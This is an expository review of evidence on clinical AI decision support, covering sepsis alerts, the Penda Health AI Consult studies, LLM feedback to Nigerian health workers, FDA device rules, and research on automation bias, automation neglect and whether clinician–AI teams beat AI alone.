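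AI Consult combines two forms of advice, alerts and second opinions. An alert interrupts a clinician who did not ask for it, perhaps about a patient they were not thinking of, so its main drawback is false alarms. A second opinion is feedback on a plan the clinician has already drafted. The clinician can compare their own view with the AI's, but the feedback comes too late to change which questions they ask the patient. Some newer tools listen to the consultation and give advice during it, which can improve the clinician's questions but can also misdirect them.

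### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals tried sepsis alerts on a large scale before they had LLM tools. The Epic Sepsis Model, the best-known failure, did badly in the independent check described earlier. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored about 590,000 patients at five American hospitals, is the best-known success. Hadweh and colleagues report that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not.

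This comparison of quick and slow responses to alerts was not randomised. Doctors confirm an alert at once when a patient has a high fever and an obvious infection. They respond more slowly to a patient with vague symptoms and several other illnesses, who may do worse whatever they do. A ward with enough nurses will answer alerts sooner and will probably also look after its patients better in other ways. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, if doctors respond fastest to the patients who are closest to death. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age or blood pressure, but not for unrecorded ones. Because every patient in the comparison had an alert, the result shows at most the value of responding quickly, and some doctors would have responded just as quickly without the software.

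Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have had more modest results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes one with 598 emergency patients at a single hospital. A warning in the record, together with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Much of the effect may be due to the pharmacist, since the message went straight to somebody who could supply the drug. In a Thai trial, 68.4% of patients in the alert group had antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% in the control group. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46, at a hospital that was already quick.

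Such trials are rare. According to another review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured results in real care, not just diagnostic accuracy. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* cites a study in which sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after an emergency department introduced alerts for nurses, but this was a before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as the before-and-after studies of brain haemorrhage. There is fairly good evidence that alerts get antibiotics to patients sooner, but weaker evidence that they save lives.

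### The first Penda Health study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda switched on AI Consult for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran without showing alerts, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda and OpenAI, report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who judged the care.

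Those 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows what they found for the main study period, which began on 1 March. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied error rate, without and with AI |
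|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

These are large gains for a cheap tool, though the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI.

In the first month after the software was switched on, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Clinicians left the final alert red in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits left in red dropped to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The study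 therefore tested the software together with a management campaign, and a hospital that buys only the software would probably see a smaller reduction in errors.

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to practise better medicine. But Penda had set the tool to show red when vital signs were missing from the record, so clinicians may partly have learned to record what the tool checked for.

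The same doubt applies to the error rates, because the physicians judged visits from the written records. If a clinician asks about allergies but does not write down the answer, the record looks as if they never asked. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where longer notes are easiest to mistake for more thorough questioning. Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). This makes the measurements noisy, but such noise would not by itself favour the AI group.

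Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had these answers for fewer than 40% of visits. Patients' opinions may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. They were less likely to seek help elsewhere after a visit in which the physicians thought the medicines inappropriate (7.9%) than after one with only appropriate medicines (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

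### The randomised trial

A second study at Penda tested the effect on patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial that ran in 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 of them to use AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments telephoned patients after three and 14 days. Expert physicians then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or being harmed by, for example, a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

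Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). These raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, and a ratio above 1 means more failures with AI. The trial's main analysis, which adjusts for the clinic and the clinical officer, gives an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), or fewer failures with AI.

The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups saw patients in different places. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 of the trial's patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, because patients there are sicker or find it easier to come back, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

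| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |
| Without AI | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in each clinic, and does worse in total only because most of its patients went to clinic A. One officer with many patients and many failures can have a similar effect on the raw count, but the adjusted analysis accounts for all those patients having seen the same person.

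The adjusted figure is better because it mostly compares patients within the same clinic. The estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The interval also includes no effect and a slight increase in failures. The trial does not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure, much less that it causes it.

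Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. On roughly the same statistical assumptions, confirming an effect of the size they estimated would take about 45,000 patients. For hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer, they put the number above 100,000. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, gives another explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many illnesses in primary care clear up by themselves, he says, so even much better reasoning changes few outcomes.

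The press release also calls the tool safe, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms, according to the paper. Hospital admissions and deaths were about equally common with AI (14) and without it (17), and reviewers attributed none of them to the software.

### Better notes and ignored alerts

The trial repeated the earlier finding about records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which group each belonged to, and the odds of a better rating with AI were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 for the completeness of the note and 1.71 for the treatment plan. More specific measures did not show similar improvements. Among the patients with a fever whom the researchers checked, officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% and officers without it to 79%. Officers with the tool were also no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. Some of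 these groups were small (only 315 patients had a fever), so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

The expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the AI's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 3.1%, unsafe and inappropriate 1.1% |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
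| Was the officer's choice to follow it or not justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

About 92% of the advice was acceptable, yet officers fully followed less than a fifth of it, and the panel disapproved of most of their choices. At least 521 of the 716 choices it found unjustified involved advice that the officer followed only partly or not at all, even assuming that the panel objected to every case of full compliance. The larger problem here seems to have been that officers rejected good advice, whereas researchers usually worry that clinicians will accept too much from AI.

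Even a perfect model could improve only the 8% or so of red-alert advice that the panel did not rate as appropriate. GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would not stop officers from disregarding appropriate advice.

The officers may have had good reasons that the panel could not see. An officer may know that a patient cannot afford a test, has already tried the suggested drug, or looks much healthier than expected from the numbers, without writing any of this down. Only someone who examined the same patient could judge whether that explains the gap.

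### A physician who saw the same patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient and drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and drugs. An LLM commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. Next, a physician examined the patient afresh and gave the actual treatment, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. Afterwards the physician judged the health worker's draft and revised plans without being told which was which.

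Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, whether or not anybody had ordered them. The full study covers 660 patients, but the physicians' ratings cover about 450, because a software error had at first always shown them the draft before the revision.

In response to the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed the drugs for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported that the LLM had helped them give better care in 95% of visits.

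The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the drafts, and the feedback lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a necessary drug (down 2.5 points from 38%) or necessary instructions (down 2.2 points from 41%), but useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The feedback may have prevented a few of the most harmful plans, but the evidence for this was too weak to rely on.

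The laboratory results are consistent with this. Health workers with LLM feedback ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, and one came back positive. That yield of 3.7% is lower than the 11% rate of anaemia among all patients with a result, so the advice picked out patients less well than chance would have, though with only one positive test, luck may have played a part. The health workers also ordered 15 more tests for urinary tract infection, again with one positive. They ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests, which was an improvement, but the share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these three conditions barely changed.

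Health workers can misapply sound advice, as one malaria case shows. The LLM advised the health worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the health worker did the opposite, deleting the test and keeping the drug. The patient did have malaria, so the mistake would have done little harm in this instance.

Abaluck and colleagues then used a newer LLM, GPT-5, to sort each recommendation. The original LLM had suggested 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed 34% of the suggestions overall. Based on the published averages, they followed about 37% of those that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away. They barely distinguished between the two kinds, although the researchers had trained them to expect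 flawed feedback and to adopt only what they agreed with.

The LLM's poor advice was partly due to the notes it received. The researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, kept the health worker's plan and ran the LLM again. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Even with better notes, a model that reads only notes can get information about an unmentioned symptom only by prompting the health worker to ask.

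### Why reviewers of notes saw a larger benefit

Three academic physicians who had not met the patients also reviewed the plans for 59 of them, two reviewers per patient. They were much more impressed than the clinics' physicians.

| Effect of LLM feedback on the same 59 patients, in percentage points | Academic reviewers | Physicians who saw the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
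| Plans that risked long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plans judged the less harmful of the pair | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All three effects were statistically significant for the academic reviewers, and none was for the physicians on site. The researchers picked patients for whom the physician on site had rated the draft as very harmful, or had rated the revision as much more or much less harmful than the draft, so these figures do not describe the typical patient. The reviewers and the physicians on site may also disagree less than the figures in the table imply, because the sample included only 59 patients, and their estimates of long-term harm are close.

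Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The LLM often urged treating it, even though its instructions described it as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease. The academic reviewers thought this advice would help patients a lot. The physicians on site gave it less weight, perhaps because the patient had come about something else or seemed unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The academic reviewers may also have been right, since they had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The study does not show which group judged better.

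The Kenyan ratings of notes need careful interpretation. A reviewer can tell whether a plan fits the written history, and an LLM that checks plans against that history will improve the fit. Neither will notice if the history is wrong or incomplete. Korom and colleagues also had LLMs repeat the physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that an LLM may favour notes that another LLM has already shaped.

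The Nigerian design has its own weaknesses. It uses the physician's plan as the standard, but physicians also missed most of the anaemia that the laboratory found. The laboratory tests are more objective but cover only three conditions, and malaria was rare because the study took place in the dry season. The health workers knew that a physician would treat every patient, which may have made them less careful than usual about accepting advice. The study also cannot show whether the LLM's advice would have helped patients recover sooner, because no patient received a plan that the LLM had influenced. The design's great strength is that it compares two plans for the same patient, which removes differences between clinics and makes small improvements much easier to detect than in a trial like the Kenyan one. Finding so little improvement is therefore more informative here than it would be in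 a study of 660 patients split into two groups.

### Advice during the consultation

An assistant that listens to the conversation could avoid some of these limits, since it can suggest a question while the patient is still in the room. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one with 13 Spanish family doctors. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM, using cases from a set of 40 that were deliberately difficult. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could see the assistant's list of possible diagnoses and its suggested questions and examinations. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations.

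Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it, an adjusted difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctor's first choice was correct in 56% of consultations with AI and 51% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The assistant seems to have helped more with getting the right diagnosis onto the list than with ranking it first. Consultations with AI took about 35 seconds (11%) longer.

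The study tested for automation bias by also running the assistant in the background, where doctors could not see it. When its leading suggestion was wrong and visible, doctors submitted the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, they did so in 19 of 47 (40%). The same cases evidently mislead both doctors and AI, so without the hidden condition, the software would have appeared responsible for all 57%. Seeing the suggestion could explain only the difference of about 17 percentage points, which may be due to chance with so few consultations (p = 0.09). Experiments with written cases measure this bias more precisely.

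Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. If this result held up, doctors would know when to switch the assistant off. But the researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors without AI had got wrong, and each case had only about three such consultations. Some cases will have counted as hard because those few doctors were unlucky, and the next doctors would have done better with or without AI. Good luck will likewise have made some cases look easier than they were. The researchers call the finding exploratory, and the assistant's true effect probably varies much less with difficulty.

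The doctors could not use reference works or search engines in either condition, so the comparison is with doctors who could not look anything up. The simulated patients also made the task easier for the assistant. GPT-4o played the patients and was one of the models behind the assistant, and a patient played by an LLM is unlikely to mumble, contradict themselves or bring a talkative relative. The obvious next step is a trial in real consultations.

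### When advice counts as a medical device in the United States

American law treats some decision-support software as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and exempts the rest. The current explanation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. It is guidance and not binding, but the four conditions that it interprets are in a law that FDA dates to December 2016. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all of them:

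- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients remains a device.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

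The first condition rules out any program that reads chest X-rays, however a hospital uses it. For a tool that reads typed notes, the fourth condition is the hardest to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker state who the software is for and what information it needs, and explain in plain language how it works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show which facts about the patient led to the recommendation and point out missing information. In one of the FDA's examples, a program ranks treatments for depression using published studies. It counts as a device because the doctor cannot open the full studies or see which of them best match the patient.

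Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In the 2026 text, the FDA says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend one particular antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier treatment.

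Urgency is still a reason to regulate software, though the FDA's wording is now less consistent. The National Law Review notes that the FDA removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third condition, but kept it in at least one place. The fourth condition leads to much the same result, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the basis of the advice. Software that estimates long-term risk of heart disease can avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts a heart attack within 24 hours. The FDA also lists sepsis alarms as devices, so a new product like TREWS would need to meet the device rules.

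An American version of AI Consult would be a borderline case for the FDA. The tool reads notes, advises a professional and gives a reason for each alert, and a clinician treating a sore throat has time to think about the advice. But one of its red alerts in the 2025 study advised giving oxygen to an infant with low oxygen, and the FDA would probably regard that as time-critical. In Kenya, the regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit.

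The fourth condition also assumes that clinicians who can review advice will review it well. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for caution about urgent decisions, where clinicians have too little time to consider other information. But the health workers in Kano had time to revise their plans and were warned that the feedback might be wrong, and they still accepted unhelpful suggestions almost as often as helpful ones. A maker can satisfy the guidance by giving clinicians the right information in a usable form. To find out whether clinicians then choose better, the maker would have to run tests with them, and the FDA says only that usability testing may be necessary "in some cases".

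## Why clinician and AI together often do worse than the better of the two

Hospitals and regulators often rely on a clinician's review to make AI advice safe. The American health-research agency AHRQ warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. A reviewer can correct the AI's mistakes but can also overturn its correct answers, and the review improves accuracy only if the reviewer does the first more often than the second. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) use "complementarity" to mean that human and AI together do better than either alone. Experiments have found this less often than one might expect.

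### Errors caught and correct advice rejected

Suppose the AI is right with probability a. When the AI is right, the clinician's final answer is right with probability c. When the AI is wrong, the clinician's final answer is right with probability e. Then

joint accuracy = ac + (1 − a)e

The AI alone has accuracy a, so the pair beats it only if

(1 − a)e > a(1 − c)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the clinician catches an error, and the right side is the share in which the clinician rejects a correct answer.

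In an invented example, an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 patients (a = 0.9). The clinician accepts 95% of the correct answers (c = 0.95) and wrongly rejects the other 45. If the clinician also corrects 20 of the AI's 100 errors (e = 0.2), the pair is right about 875 patients, 25 fewer than the AI alone. If the clinician instead corrects 45.5% of the errors (e = 0.455), and still rejects one correct answer in twenty, the pair's accuracy is 90.05%, almost the same as the AI's alone.

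The clinician may still have gained a lot from the AI. A clinician who would have been right about 800 patients alone does better with the AI in both versions of the example, and will reasonably feel helped. Studies that compare clinicians with and without AI measure this gain, not complementarity.

As the AI improves, the clinician can reject fewer of its correct answers before the pair does worse than the AI alone. The table shows the largest share the clinician can reject before that happens.

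| AI's accuracy alone | If the clinician catches 20% of errors | If the clinician catches 45.5% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so a hospital should do the calculation separately for patients with and without the disease. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if they catch mostly dangerous errors.

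### Pooled results from experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the older research. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

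The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the pair outscored them by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the pair scored 0.54 standard deviations below it. Comparing the pair with the higher of two measured scores puts the pair at a slight disadvantage, because luck will have raised some of those scores. But this bias also applies where people were stronger, and the pair still did better in those cases.

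Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula, to reach 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they accepted every correct answer. On the hotel reviews, they must have rejected at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, even if they caught no errors. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, which means that people are worse at filtering the AI's advice on tasks where they need it more.

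Liu and colleagues have since pooled 52 health care studies and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected, according to Qian (2026) in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the conclusion more bluntly, stating that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. For LLMs, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently beat the LLM alone in studies that tested both.

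One objection to these averages is that the people in the experiments were beginners at using the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the general meta-analysis and argues that the pessimistic average is partly a product of experimental design, because most of the experiments neglected conditions that help people learn. This is plausible, since people have to find out when an adviser was wrong to learn when to distrust it. But clinicians often don't find out either. A GP who overrules a suggested diagnosis may never see the patient again, so ordinary practice may teach the GP as little as the experiments taught their participants.

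### Following wrong advice

Automation bias makes e small, because clinicians who follow automated advice despite contrary evidence will catch few of its errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

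| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners. The two columns correspond to c and e. The pretend AI was right 70% of the time, so by the formula beginners using it would score about 62%, worse than the AI alone. The very experienced radiologists would score about 71%, slightly better than the AI alone. If the AI were 90% accurate and the radiologists' habits stayed the same, even the very experienced group would score only 79%, well below the AI alone.

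The radiologists would probably behave differently with an AI that a hospital would actually buy, because no hospital would buy one that is wrong in 30% of cases. Ten correct suggestions in a row also gave them a good reason to trust the next one. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the study had no condition without AI, so it cannot show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misread anyway.

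An AI can also mislead by marking nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that some of them missed cancers because they had barely looked at the evidence, rather than because they weighed it against the AI's output and reached the wrong conclusion.

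LLM advice has a similar effect on written cases. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

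Only half of the recommendations contained errors, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably nearer 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably greater among physicians who read the recommendations.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that such results may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. Doctors also make more mistakes when they receive a false laboratory result, but that doesn't mean they are biased towards laboratories. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice, so the 14-point difference they found includes both the harm from wrong advice and the lost benefit of correct advice.

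Two more control groups would help distinguish between the explanations. The first would receive no advice, to show how many physicians make the same mistakes unaided. The second would receive the same wrong advice but believe it came from a human colleague with the same record of accuracy as the AI. If physicians followed the colleague as often as the AI, the problem would be wrong advice in general rather than excessive trust in machines.

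Some studies have included a group that received no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below its level without AI. The wrong advice therefore caused errors that the participants would not have made on their own. But this doesn't show that advice from a machine is more persuasive than advice from a person.

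The patient is affected the same way under either explanation, because e is equally low, but the choice of remedy depends heavily on which one is right. Teaching doctors to be more suspicious of machines would help if they trust machines too much, but if they are responding sensibly to a source that is usually right, it would mostly make them reject good advice.

### Ignoring good advice

A low c does as much damage as a low e, and more when the AI is usually right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) brought this to wide attention with a trial of 50 American physicians. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4, the LLM behind ChatGPT at the time. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for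 and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know who had used the LLM scored the answers.

The physicians' median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 without a physician, its median score was 92%, well above the physicians' median with or without its help.

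The physicians seem to have rejected good advice, but they may also have failed to obtain it from the LLM. The researchers had refined their instructions to the LLM over several attempts and gave it each case in full. The physicians got no such instructions, and about three in five used LLMs less than once a month or had used one at most once. Goh and colleagues suggest that better instructions, or instructions built into the software, might have closed some of the gap. The scoring may also have favoured the LLM, which can write out evidence for and against three diagnoses in seconds, whereas a physician short of time may omit points that seem obvious. The LLM's score also comes from only three runs through six cases.

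An experiment with chest X-rays gives clearer evidence of under-use, because the radiologists did not have to ask for the AI's assessment. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, described it at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists by one measure and 90% by another, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar's team found that the radiologists gave the AI's assessment less weight than it deserved, which the team calls automation neglect. The output helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, and it made the radiologists' assessments worse when the AI was uncertain.

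The same clinician can show both automation neglect and automation bias. A radiologist who insists on their own reading of a clear image may defer to the AI on a confusing one. If the AI also does badly on confusing images, the radiologist will ignore it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Whether clinicians trust the AI in the right cases therefore matters more than how much they trust it on average. The health workers in Kano accepted helpful and harmful suggestions at almost the same rate, so changing their overall level of trust would not have solved their problem.

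### AI alone in simulated cases

Since the trial with GPT-4, AI systems have pulled further ahead of physicians on simulated cases. Medical Economics describes several comparisons that Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors collected for an essay in the journal *JAMA* in August 2026:

- OpenAI's o3 named the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.
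- Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which orders tests step by step, reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians in 56 difficult cases. It also spent 19.1% less per case.
- Google's AMIE questioned simulated patients in 159 consultations. Physicians judged its medical history-taking favourably in 85% of them, compared with 50% for human physicians.

Emanuel and colleagues conclude that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, a physician who corrects it will probably make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. One of the four authors runs the AI health company Curai Health, and another has investments in Curai and OpenAI, but their argument about physician corrections follows from the accounting above. If an AI is right 95% of the time and physicians catch a fifth of its errors, the physicians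 must accept about 99% of its correct answers to match the AI's accuracy.

The simulations don't show how often a physician would catch the AI's errors, because nobody reviewed its answers. They also put the physicians at a disadvantage. Those competing with MAI-DxO had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. The AI also worked from facts that somebody had already collected and written down. In a clinic, a physician may overrule the AI because the patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest. Doing so can improve on even a very accurate AI, because the physician is using information the AI never had.

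To find out whether clinicians' edits lower accuracy on a particular task, a hospital could compare the AI's original answers and the clinicians' final answers with what later turned out to be true, and count how many edits corrected an error and how many introduced one. This works for a fracture that a later scan confirms, but works badly for a sore throat that would have cleared up anyway, and it may miss rare errors that kill patients. If the edits do lower accuracy, the hospital can no longer defend them as a safety measure for that task. It could stop asking for them, or allow them only when the clinician records a fact that the AI lacked. It would also have to decide who is responsible for a mistake that no clinician reviewed.

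### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a clinician who trusts the AI as much as its accuracy warrants can go wrong by treating its output as independent of their own reading. Suppose one in ten patients with a certain cough has pneumonia, odds of 1 to 9. A doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. This raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. An AI then flags the X-ray as pneumonia, and its flags are also six times as common in patients who have it. If the doctor multiplies by six again, the odds become 36 to 9 and the probability 80%. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, the flag adds no information and the probability is still 40%. A doctor who treats whenever the probability seems to exceed 50% would then treat these patients, even though six in ten of them don't have pneumonia.

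This mistake is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of it. In the model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of the information the AI adds to what the human already knows, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. AI advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the added value. This can happen even if the advice would help a human who used it perfectly.

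The result depends on the overlap, which Amin and colleagues define as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given the human's own. They then work out who should decide as the AI improves:

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Human with AI, then AI alone |
| Intermediate | Human alone, then human with AI, then AI alone |
| High | Human alone, then AI alone |

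With high overlap, the model has no stage at which the human should see the advice. In all three rows, AI alone eventually performs best, but only because the model assumes that the AI keeps improving while people never learn to use it better. The model shows that a hospital can't decide whether to display an AI's advice based on accuracy alone. Someone would still have to measure where real clinical tasks fall in the table.

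When a radiologist and an AI have only the same X-ray to go on, the information they draw from it probably overlaps a lot. The overlap is probably much smaller between a physician who has examined the patient and an AI that analyses a long heart recording. An LLM that reads a clinician's notes has no facts about the patient that the clinician lacks, though it may well draw on more information about rare diseases.

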